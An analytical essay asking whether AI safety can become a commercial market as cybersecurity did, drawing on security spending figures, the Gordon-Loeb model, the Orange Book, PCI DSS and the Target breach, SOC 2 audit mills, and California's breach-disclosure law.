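# How cybersecurity became a market, and what that predicts for AI safety

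## The comparison and the economics behind it

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them against people who want to steal, alter or block them. Companies and governments buy firewalls, monitoring software and consultants' time, and forecasters expect them to spend about $250 billion on cybersecurity in 2026. AI safety is a younger and far smaller field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether because people misuse them, because they fail, or because they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Grants and AI companies have paid for much of the research. Some investors and researchers now expect customers to pay for part of it, and they cite cybersecurity as the precedent.

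In *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, the investor Geoff Ralston describes cybersecurity as "now a $300b industry". He argues that it does not slow the internet economy down, because companies can grow online only when users and partners trust their systems, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. Ralston, who was president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator until 2022, has a financial stake in this prediction because he now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in AI safety companies. One of these companies offers cryptographic proof of where an AI computation is running, and another develops insurance standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Ralston thinks profit-driven work alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and that these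 call for public investment. He offers no rule for telling which dangers companies can handle and which need public money.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn estimates how large the market for AI safety tools could become. He works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and now also builds tools for monitoring AI coding agents. He writes that IT security is "about 5-10%" of the size of the IT market. If AI takes over a growing part of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe, and the market for those tools could reach a meaningful percentage of the whole economy. His estimate applies the ratio from IT security to the future size of the AI market. Readers can check the ratio now, but not the future size of the market, which depends on how far AI spreads. Hobbhahn argues separately that products built for today's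 systems will help with far more capable ones.

### How large the security market is

Gartner, a market-research firm, forecasts both IT and security spending. Its October 2026 table, reprinted in Kathy Gibson's *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (2026) on the trade site IT-Online, puts world IT spending in 2026 at $6,391 billion. Its security forecast of 24 September, as reported in Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast* (2026), is $247.5 billion, or 3.9% of that total. Excluding the $1,352 billion of communications services from the IT figure raises the share to 4.9%. The share was no higher a year earlier. Gartner (2025) forecast $213 billion of security spending for 2025, 3.8% of the $5,577 billion that Gartner (2026) gives for all IT in that year. Security spending in 2026 would have to be $320 billion to reach the bottom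 of Hobbhahn's range and $639 billion to reach the top.

In *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026*, Perini and Soltysik (2026) of the rival firm IDC give a higher estimate of $308 billion for the year, which is close to Ralston's number. That would be 4.8% of Gartner's total for IT spending, or 6.1% excluding communications services, though these percentages are rough because they divide one firm's count by another's. A share of about 4 to 6% seems fair. At least on these totals, Hobbhahn's lower figure is defensible but his upper one is not.

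There is also some reason to doubt that the ratio carries over to AI. Gartner expects spending on data-centre systems to rise by 73.8% in 2026, to $879 billion, mainly because of AI, and total IT spending to rise by 14.5%. It expects security spending to rise by 13.6% in current dollars, or 12.7% at constant exchange rates. The 2027 forecasts are $276.1 billion for security and $7,352 billion for IT, which would lower security's share slightly, to just under 3.8%. The AI build-out is therefore going ahead without a matching rise in security purchases. Gartner (2026) puts spending on tools for securing AI itself at $2.8 billion in 2026, about 1% of the security total.

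The market has clearly grown over the longer run, but its growth rate is uncertain. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) cites Gartner for a market in "IT security tools" of over $60 billion in 2013, about a quarter of the 2026 figure. The two numbers may not cover the same things, because the 2026 total includes $93.5 billion of services such as consulting and outsourced monitoring. Gartner has also changed its categories. In February 2024, its *Forecast Analysis* (2024) gave $185 billion for 2023 under "information security and risk management". Six months later, Gartner (2024) gave a lower figure for 2024, $183.9 billion, under "information security", although it was reporting healthy growth throughout. The following summer it raised the 2024 figure to $193 billion.

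The estimates for 2026 have also risen slightly. The figure was $240 billion in July 2025, and *Forecast*, a summary on Gartner's site by Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), gave $244 billion that September. A year later the estimate was $247.5 billion. Combining all these figures into one series gives growth of roughly 11% a year since 2013, though the second digit is not very reliable.

The market began with products that were easy to sell. Personal computers started catching viruses in numbers in the late 1980s, often from borrowed floppy disks, and owners could usually see that something was wrong. Antivirus software could scan the disk and remove the virus without any change to the computer or help from its maker. Firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world, sold in the 1990s for similar reasons. Companies were connecting to the internet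 and had begun to hear about break-ins, and they could install a firewall without changing the systems behind it. In both cases, the buyer was also the one an attack would have harmed. Endpoint protection, which grew out of antivirus software, and firewall equipment still make up about a sixth of the total market, at $20.9 billion and $19.3 billion in 2026, according to Gartner figures reported by Software Strategies Blog.

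### Why some protection finds no buyer

Plenty of useful security work has never sold like that, and economists have fairly old explanations for why people may not pay for something they value.

The first concerns public goods, which many can use at once and which are hard to keep from people who don't pay. Suppose 10,000 firms build their products on the same freely available code. A thorough audit would cost $1 million and save each firm $500 by finding flaws before criminals do. The audit would save the firms $5 million in total, but no single firm will buy it, because that firm would be spending $1 million to save $500.

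If each firm paid $100, together they could cover the cost of the audit, and each would come out $400 ahead. But everyone gets the corrected code, so a firm that doesn't contribute comes out $500 ahead if the others still pay for the audit. Using a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding, and if enough firms try to free-ride, the audit never happens.

The result depends on how the benefit is spread. If one of the 10,000 firms is large enough to save $1.5 million from the audit, it will buy the audit on its own and the rest will benefit for free. A government could also fund the audit by charging every firm $100. Or a seller might exclude non-payers, for example by selling a service that monitors each subscriber's own copy of the code. But the flaw would remain in the code for everyone else, and a thriving market in monitoring would not be evidence that anyone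 had paid for the audit.

Free-riding is one effect of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. The audit creates such a benefit, but in security the costs have attracted more attention. Romanosky and colleagues borrow an example from the economics of accidents. A driver weighs the trouble of driving carefully against the damage she expects to pay for, so if pedestrians bear part of the damage, she will take less care than she should. A company that holds customers' records is in much the same position, because customers bear part of the harm from a breach but have no say in how the company guards the data. Identity theft had 16.6 million household victims in the United States in 2012, with losses of $24.7 billion, and company breaches account for some of that.

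Cash machines are the standard example. In an early American dispute, a customer said she had not made a withdrawal, the bank's expert said she must have, and the court believed the customer. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed electronic transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer, and many American banks put video cameras in their machines. British banks were under no such pressure, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend had robbed them. The banks eventually admitted to an error rate of 1 in 34,000, which implied some 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions a year on roughly a billion transactions.

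Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (December 2001) argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to weak technical measures. Many people date the economics of security from that paper, according to *Security Economics*, his later history of the field. Cash machines became the field's standard example. *The economics of information security* (Lippard, 2007) explains that American rules held banks liable, which gave them a reason to secure their systems, while British rules held customers liable and gave banks no such reason. Britain later reversed its position. British banks could have bought cameras too, but liability determined which banks wanted them. *Economics of Information Security* (Schneier, 2005) gives the same account of the Netherlands and adds the example of hospital record systems, which had full billing features for the administrators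 who specified them but did less well at protecting patients' privacy.

Even a buyer who bears the whole loss may be unable to tell a good product from a bad one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof, using the example of used cars, called this a "market for lemons", where good products cannot earn a higher price than bad ones because buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose a thorough security test costs the tester $80,000 and is worth $100,000 to the client, while a shallow one costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If clients cannot tell them apart and expect an even mix, they will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Thorough testers would lose at least $20,000 on every job, so they leave the business. Clients then come to expect the shallow test and pay $20,000. The client and the thorough tester miss a trade that would have left them $20,000 of gain to share.

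Security buyers have difficulty judging whether a product works. A year without a known break-in may mean that the product worked, that nobody attacked, or that someone broke in and the company has not noticed. Antivirus software gave buyers some evidence by reporting what it had caught, but it could not report what it had missed.

### How much a firm should spend on itself

Without these difficulties, a firm would bear its entire loss and know exactly what its money would buy. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, gave the usual answer to how much such a firm should spend on security.

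Let *L* be the loss if a breach happens, *v* the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security, and *S(z, v)* the chance that remains after it spends an amount *z*. Without the spending, the expected loss is *v × L*. With it, the expected loss is *S(z, v) × L*. The net benefit of the investment is therefore

*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

and the firm should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a system with no vulnerability stays safe, that spending nothing leaves the chance at *v*, and that each further dollar lowers the chance by less than the dollar before. For two broad families of formula that behave like this, they showed that the best *z* is never more than *v × L* divided by *e* (about 2.718), or about 37% of the expected loss. Romanosky and colleagues give the limit as less than one-third,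 which is a little low. They also report a less famous conclusion of the model, that a firm should not necessarily fix its most severe weaknesses first. It should put the money where the next dollar buys the largest reduction in expected loss.

Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $2 million, so the ceiling on sensible spending is about $736,000. How close to the ceiling it should go depends on how much the spending reduces the chance of a breach. Suppose that spending *z* million dollars lowers the chance to 20% divided by (1 + 2*z*), so the first $500,000 cuts it in half. Suppose also that a breach would cost the firm's customers another $30 million, none of which the firm has to repay. The last column of the table includes the customers' losses.

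| Spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus the firm's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $2.00m | $8.00m |
| $0.25m | 13.3% | $1.58m | $5.58m |
| $0.5m | 10% | $1.50m | $4.50m |
| $1.0m | 6.7% | $1.67m | $3.67m |
| $1.5m | 5% | $2.00m | $3.50m |
| $2.0m | 4% | $2.40m | $3.60m |

The firm does best by spending $500,000 and accepting a one-in-ten chance of a breach. The best amount for the firm and its customers together is $1.5 million, but at that level the firm is no better off than if it had spent nothing. Romanosky and colleagues quote companies as claiming that securing a system costs more than suffering a breach, which may be correct if they count only their own costs.

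Romanosky and colleagues model the share of customers' harm that the firm bears as a number between 0 and 1. In the example, a firm with a share of 0 stops spending at $500,000, while a firm with a share of 1 spends $1.5 million. Real shares fall in between, because American state laws typically compensate customers for only part of their financial loss and generally not for their time and trouble.

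The 37% limit holds if each further dollar removes no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before (that is, if the logarithm of *S* is convex in *z*). People who cite the limit tend to leave out this condition. If *R* is the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, *z\**, then the last dollar spent saves one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss, *v × L*, must be at least *R* multiplied by *e* to the power *z\*/R*. With *x* = *z\*/R*, this means *z\** is at most *v × L* times *xe*⁻ˣ, which is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%.

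The limit can fail when the condition isn't met. If the firm with a $2 million expected loss has only one remedy available, a $1.9 million replacement system that removes the risk entirely, it should buy the system, even though that means spending 95% of the expected loss. Security purchases are sometimes all-or-nothing like this. The rule is more reliable for patching, training and monitoring, where a firm can buy a bit more or a bit less.

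A larger reservation concerns *L*, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $50 million could cause $1 billion of damage, it will choose its precautions as if the loss were about $50 million, even where the law makes it liable for everything. This seldom matters much for an ordinary data breach, but it may matter more than anything else in the model for the dangers that Ralston reserves for public investment, because no amount of liability after the event would make the developer bear the full loss.

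### Four questions for each case

The history of cybersecurity contains cases of nearly every combination of these problems. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Does the loss fall on the buyer? For the office that bought a firewall it mostly did. For a British bank with a faulty cash machine it did not, until the rules changed.

2. Can others benefit without paying? The answer depends on the form in which someone sells the work as well as on the work itself, as with the audit of shared code and the service that watches each subscriber's copy.

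3. Can the buyer tell whether the product works? A partial answer is common. Buyers may be able to see that a product does something, and even count what it does, without learning how much of the danger remains.

4. Does a law, contract or insurer require it? A requirement can create customers where the other three answers are discouraging. The Federal Reserve did it by moving the loss onto the banks and leaving them to choose the remedy. Other rules name the remedy, and these tend to produce compliance spending: money that an organisation spends to satisfy a law, contract or auditor, whether or not it lowers the risk.

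## Security standards: the Orange Book, payment-card rules and the Target breach

Rules that name a remedy often take the form of a standard, a written list of what a product or organisation must do to count as secure. The US Defense Department published one for makers of computer systems in 1983, hoping that ratings would make secure products sell, but hardly anyone bought the systems that earned the higher ratings. In 2004 the payment-card networks published a standard for every business that handles card data, and businesses have been paying to comply with it since.

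### Why the military wanted a standard

Early computers mostly ran one batch of work at a time in a locked room, so the lock protected the data as well as the machine. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, and a locked door could not stop one user from reading another's files.

Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but sometimes had to classify a mission. By 1970 it wanted to plan the classified missions on the same mainframes that staff without security clearance used. Lipner was a reviewer of the Orange Book and later led Microsoft's programme for developing secure software.

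In 1970 a Defense Department task force told the military that nobody could build such a system with the technology of the time. Two years later an Air Force panel estimated that lacking one cost $100 million a year, and proposed a research programme. Its main idea was a "reference monitor", a part of the system that checks every request for data against the security policy, protects itself from tampering and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The panel assumed that once the research was finished, the government would order secure systems and suppliers would build them.

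The Air Force began to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, along these lines. But some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, headquarters never fully funded the work, and the project collapsed in 1976. By the end of the decade, the Defense Department planned to publish criteria and rate the products that companies were already selling, rather than order special systems. Computer companies disliked this approach less.

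In 1981 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-making, opened a centre to do the rating. The criteria came out in August 1983 and are usually called the Orange Book, after the colour of their cover. NIST (1985) dates the revised edition to 26 December 1985 and lists some of the companion guides, which had lavender, purple and brown covers.

### The classes and how a product earned one

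The Orange Book had seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. The table's last column adds up Lipner's yearly counts of completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998. The counts include new versions of products that had already passed and a few databases and network components.

| Class | Name | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing | – |
| C1 | Discretionary security | Users control who can read their files | 1 |
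| C2 | Controlled access | Individual logins, a record of who did what, clearing of reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labelled security | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | Labels throughout, and a design that evaluators can analyse | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | A formal specification and proofs about the design | 4 |

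The biggest change comes between C2 and B1. At C2, anyone allowed to read a secret file can copy its contents into another file and give everyone access to the copy. A malicious program running under that person's account can do the same without their knowledge. From B1 upwards, every file has a secrecy label and every user has a clearance, and the system blocks transfers from a higher level to a lower one. Specialists call this mandatory access control because users cannot waive it.

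The NSA's centre expected companies to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then do the serious work of building systems for B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" and assumed that customers would want mandatory controls.

To get a rating, a company submitted its product to a team of evaluators from the government and government-funded research centres, who studied the product and its documentation and decided which class it met. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it C1. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought that adding this safeguard would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the safeguard and got C2.

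Many other disputes came from the Orange Book's wording. Evaluators had to decide, for example, whether the login rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could touch the hardware anyway. An online forum for evaluators and companies collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In a 1988 entry, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding design documents for C2 and B1 products, which the Orange Book had barely asked for. Companies hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, but their own developers didn't use the documents.

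Evaluation could take so long that a product was out of date by the time it was rated. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 and received a C2 rating for it in July 1995, two months after a newer version went on sale.

### Why the higher ratings didn't sell

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had a rating of B2 or above. Digital Equipment, then a large computer maker, cancelled a highly secure system that year because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Of the 76 evaluations in the table, only 15 were at B2 or above.

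Commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls. A company wants to keep its payroll private and its accounts correct, but it rarely sorts employees by clearance. Even the military found strict labels awkward. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on a message system, the labels made the system almost unusable. Designers could exempt some trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were supposed to give.

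Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes applied to standalone systems, but by the 1990s most organisations were connecting their machines to networks. In 2001, a critic in Information Security News thought this alone had doomed the scheme.

In 1987 the government tried to create the missing demand by requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994, so the rule seems to have had an effect. But most companies submitted their standard operating systems, and agencies complied by buying what they would probably have bought anyway.

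Lipner credits the Orange Book with making companies more aware of security, though he doubts its benefits outweighed its costs. C2-style features are now common in operating systems, but he leaves open whether companies would have added them without the Orange Book. He thinks the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

Other countries had set up their own schemes, partly because the American one accepted only American vendors. A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By 2015, seventeen countries evaluated products under it and nine more accepted the results.

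This made evaluation cheaper for exporters but did not obviously make products safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features in future.

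### What Baker and Microsoft take from this for AI

In 2025 Microsoft published *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a set of case studies on testing in eight fields, from aviation to medicines. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the one on cybersecurity. He argues that standards backed by testing are still the closest thing computer security has to an answer, but calls them "at best a partial success". He attributes much of their failure to politics and policy, and expects AI standards to succeed and fail in similar ways.

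Microsoft's summary of the project, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, draws a more specific warning from him, that early design choices carry the "DNA" of the moment they were made and are hard to scale down or undo later. The Orange Book, for example, was built around a problem the Air Force had in 1970, and companies were still answering questions about secrecy labels when their customers had begun to worry about the internet. An AI standard written around the failures of today's chatbots could become a similar burden.

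Microsoft also contrasts fields that require strict testing before a product goes on sale, such as aviation, with fields where a system's environment changes constantly, such as cybersecurity. In fields of the second kind, tests may be more useful for identifying risks than for triggering penalties. For AI, Microsoft recommends that testers define carefully what they are measuring and why, use standard methods, and explain what a result means for risk. These requirements are sensible, but Microsoft develops and sells AI systems, so it has an interest in the lighter regime.

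RAND researchers give more weight to enforcement. To learn how to strengthen security at AI developers, they studied compliance regimes in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements that make them work: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The Orange Book had an institution, requirements and very thorough verification, but a company that bought an unrated system faced no penalty. The card networks were able to impose penalties on their own customers.

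### How the card networks made merchants comply

Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail* traces two standards that the payments industry uses for its equipment, the Common Criteria and FIPS-140, back to the Orange Book. FIPS-140 covers cryptographic hardware and software. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies instead to the organisations that handle card data.

A card payment usually involves two banks, the one that issued the customer's card and the one that handles the shop's payments, connected by a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If thieves steal card numbers from the shop and make counterfeit cards, the issuing banks have to refund customers and replace the cards. Left to itself, the shop would have little reason to spend money on preventing this. This is the same externality as with the cash machines, except that here the banks bear the losses.

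Five card networks (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) combined their separate security programmes into one standard in December 2004, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements. Among other things, merchants must use firewalls, change default passwords, limit which employees can see card data, encrypt it when sending it over public networks, keep logs and test their systems regularly.

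The networks enforce the standard through contracts, so it needed no legislation. If a merchant falls short, the network can fine the merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. The largest merchants undergo an assessment every year, usually by an outside firm the council has approved, while smaller ones assess themselves by questionnaire. A merchant that objects can stop accepting cards, but a large retailer can hardly do that.

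In the Orange Book, the Defense Department told vendors what to build and hoped that customers would buy it. The card networks instead imposed security requirements on the customers, and vendors of firewalls, scanners and logging software then sought their business.

Merchants can also lower the cost of compliance by keeping card data on a small part of their network, because the standard then applies to fewer systems. This can also reduce the risk if that part really is separate from the rest.

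### How the attackers got into Target

Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed an assessment of its card systems in September 2013, and two months later attackers were inside its network. The fullest public account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

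The attackers started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the breach, someone sent Fazio emails containing malware and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on the free version of an anti-malware program, which did not check files as they arrived.

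The attackers used the stolen login to enter Target's network on 12 November. How they got from a billing system to the cash registers is still unclear, but Target had apparently not isolated the two properly. Between 15 and 28 November they tested their software on a few registers, and by 30 November they had infected most of them. The software copied card details from a register's memory just before encryption. A basic version cost around $2,000 on criminal forums. A specialist at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", but an official at the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it was "incredibly sophisticated".

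Target had good tools for detecting this. Its antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November a FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed a program for moving the stolen data out, and again when they installed new versions around 2 December. The system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, and its security staff did not act on the alerts. According to a press account that Schneier reproduces in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, the alerts came before any card data had left the network.

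Over the following two weeks, the attackers sent 11 gigabytes of data out through a server in Russia. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Justice Department called. It confirmed the theft publicly on 19 December, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs reported it. The attackers had taken the details of 40 million credit and debit cards. In January Target said they had also taken names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million people.

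Nobody outside Target knows exactly why its staff ignored the alerts. The Senate staff suggest that the system may have raised so many false alarms that these alerts looked like more of them. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate that the company was asking hard questions about its judgments (Advisen, 2014). Target had bought a product that worked but had not arranged for anyone to act on what it found. It is harder for an assessor to check whether anyone acts on the alerts than whether the product is installed.

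### What the certificate was worth

The assessor had examined the part of Target's network that handled payment cards, but the attackers entered through another part. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. The contractor's billing system was not technically part of that network, and according to a former manager, Target seldom asked small contractors for a second factor. Target could therefore meet the standard in September even though attackers could still reach its registers through a contractor's login in November.

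One breach at a certified merchant doesn't show that certification achieves nothing. Suppose certification cuts a merchant's annual risk of a breach by two-thirds, from 3% to 1%, and 950 of 1,000 merchants are certified. In an average year there would be 9.5 breaches at certified merchants and 1.5 at the others, so certified merchants would make up 86% of the victims.

A fair test would compare breach rates between certified and uncertified companies rather than count victims, and even that would be difficult. Careful companies may find it easier to get certified, and they would have had fewer breaches anyway. Assessors might also judge a company more harshly after a breach, and relying on that later judgment would make compliance look more effective than it was. The disappointing record of the Common Criteria is stronger evidence than the Target case because it covers evaluated products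 in general, but it concerns software rather than merchants.

### What the breach cost Target

The law firm Mintz's *Target Data Breach Price Tag* (2015) sets out the costs that Target reported to investors for the first two years.

| | Breach expenses | Insurance | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $61m | $44m | $17m |
| 2014 | $191m | $46m | $145m |
| Total | $252m | $90m | $162m |

Insurance covered about 36% of Target's breach expenses up to the end of 2014. Target recorded another $5 million of insurance recoveries in 2017 and $17 million in 2019.

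Most of the 2014 figure came from a single charge. Kell (2014) reported that Target booked $148 million in the second quarter, mainly for actual and possible claims, including those of the card networks. These were largely other people's losses, which contracts and lawsuits shifted back to Target, the company whose security had failed. Customers were still not compensated for their lost time.

The effect on Target's business is harder to measure. MPR News' *Data breach takes toll on Target profit* (2014) reported that net earnings for the holiday quarter fell by almost half from a year earlier, to $520 million, and that sales at established stores fell 2.5%. But Target was also losing money on an expansion into Canada, so the breach explains only part of the drop in earnings. Target's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced these results, perhaps because investors had feared worse. The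 net cost of the breach through the end of 2014 was $162 million, less than a third of that quarter's profit.

### What companies bought afterwards

Target brought forward a $100 million plan to put chips in its own payment cards and chip readers in its stores. Chips make stolen card numbers much less useful for counterfeiting, so the plan addressed the harm from the next theft more than the way the attackers had got in. The $100 million is also a poor measure of the breach's effect, because Target had already intended to spend some or all of it later. In recent filings, Target lists annual security training for employees, outside companies that assess and test its defences, and insurance.

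JPMorgan Chase is another often-cited example. In October 2014 the bank disclosed that intruders had taken contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that month that the bank would probably double its annual security budget of about $250 million within five years.

Doubling the budget in five years takes growth of only about 15% a year, which is less dramatic than it sounds. If the bank's budget had grown with the security market, at about 11% a year, it would have reached about $420 million without any breach, so the breach may account for some $80 million of the promised $500 million. Dimon was also describing an intention, and banks had other reasons to spend more, including pressure from regulators.

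A breach can still give companies a reason to spend more on security. The theft from Target did not make the next attack on a retailer more likely, but it gave managers better information. Target (2017) told its investors that every incident it had experienced until 2013 was insignificant. A company with that history could easily underestimate both the chance of a breach and the size of the loss in its own version of the Gordon–Loeb calculation. After a public breach, the company and its competitors have a figure for the loss that is difficult to dispute. The extra spending then corrects their earlier underestimates, and may level off once every company has made the correction.

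### Who pays the auditor

The Orange Book's evaluators worked for the government, which wanted the secure systems for itself, and companies found them slow and exasperating. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor generally pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Merchants also choose and pay the assessors who decide whether they comply with PCI DSS. Both arrangements give evaluators less reason to be strict, because their income depends on the companies they evaluate.

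The arrangement is most visible in SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company, usually a seller of software or online services, protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The law rarely requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers often refuse to sign a contract without one.

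Suppose a software company needs a report to win a contract. A thorough auditor charges $40,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that would delay the contract. A lenient auditor charges $10,000 and never finds anything. If the customer will accept either report, the software company has good reason to hire the lenient auditor.

In Akerlof's market for lemons, good products disappear because buyers cannot recognise them. A company buying a security audit may know which auditor is better, but this doesn't help, because its customers are the ones who need a thorough audit. If the customers commissioned audits themselves, a company with 200 customers would face 200 largely overlapping audits, or the customers would have to share the cost of one, and some would free-ride. Having the audited company pay avoids both problems but creates a conflict of interest.

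Demand for such reports is considerable. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates that Vanta, which sells software for preparing them, had about $220 million in annual recurring revenue at the time of its 2025 funding round, and that its competitor Drata had $98 million in January 2025.

In March 2026 a scandal broke over Delve, a smaller competitor that had promised to get companies through compliance unusually fast. An anonymous article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the company of inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and using firms in India that approved whatever they received. *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (Shnider, 2026) says the fabrications included notes of board meetings that never took place. Shnider works for a company that sells security assessments and so competes with the firms accused.

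According to Cyber Matters, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical apart from the company name, down to the grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports claimed that the company had no security incidents during the period. Inc. reported that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

This evidence varies in strength. Cyber Matters treats 259 clean records as close to a miracle, but that depends on how common incidents are. If each company had a 5% chance of a reportable incident, the odds of 259 clean records would be around one in 600,000. With a 1% chance, which is conceivable for small start-ups over a few months, they would be about one in 13. Identical wording could come from a template, as Delve says. The most damaging allegation, if true, is that auditors' conclusions were complete before the client had described its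 business, which a template would not explain.

So far these are accusations from an anonymous source, and much of the commentary comes from people who sell rival services. But concern about cheap audits extends beyond Delve. In *Boardroom*, a column in the magazine of the internal auditors' professional body, Kelly (2026) urges company boards to question how reliable "SOC audit mills" are.

Issuing or relying on a flawed certificate does carry risks. Auditors can lose their licence or reputation, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies relying on such a certificate may themselves be liable. Several of Delve's customers announced that they were moving to competitors, and Sacra expects the established firms to benefit. But apparently nobody noticed the problems until a leak, after hundreds of reports had gone out.

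### The four questions

| | Orange Book | PCI DSS | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss fall on the buyer? | For the military, largely; few companies feared the loss that the higher classes prevented | Partly, because contracts send fraud losses back to the merchant | Partly, since the company's customers share the harm |
| Can others benefit without paying? | Yes, where companies built C2 features into standard products | Yes, card-issuing banks and shoppers do | Yes, one report serves every customer |
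| Can the buyer tell whether it works? | The rating showed which features a product had, not how it would stand up to attack | Poorly; Target passed two months before its breach | The company may know, but its customers see only the report |
| Does anything require it? | From 1987, for national security systems | Yes, the card networks' contracts | Usually the customer's contract |

The answers to the last question explain most of the difference in sales. Where a requirement existed and refusing it was expensive, customers bought even though they could not judge what they were buying, but they tended to buy only enough to meet the requirement. Agencies that had to use C2 systems bought them, and the market for B2 and above stayed tiny. Companies that need a SOC 2 report have a reason to look for the quickest one. Such a standard can lead buyers to spend a great deal, but they spend it on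 whatever the assessor checks.

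## Breach-disclosure laws and what they made companies buy

A breach-disclosure law requires an organisation to tell people when an outsider may have obtained their data, on the theory that fear of embarrassment and expense will make organisations more careful. It does not involve an assessor or prescribe safeguards. California passed the first such law in 2002, and every American state now has one. Because the states passed their laws in different years, economists can compare companies that already had to disclose breaches with similar companies that did not.

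### California's law and its copies

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1386 on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It requires state agencies and anyone who does business in the state to notify residents promptly after discovering that an outsider has obtained their personal information. Personal information means a name together with something like a Social Security number, a driving-licence number, or an account number and its password. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses a Californian's details has to notify the Californian.

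The law makes an exception for encrypted data, which can be read only with a key. A thief who steals an encrypted laptop should get nothing useful from it, so the exception spares people unnecessary notification letters. According to *Encryption Safe Harbours* (2021), such exceptions were also meant to get companies and public bodies to adopt encryption.

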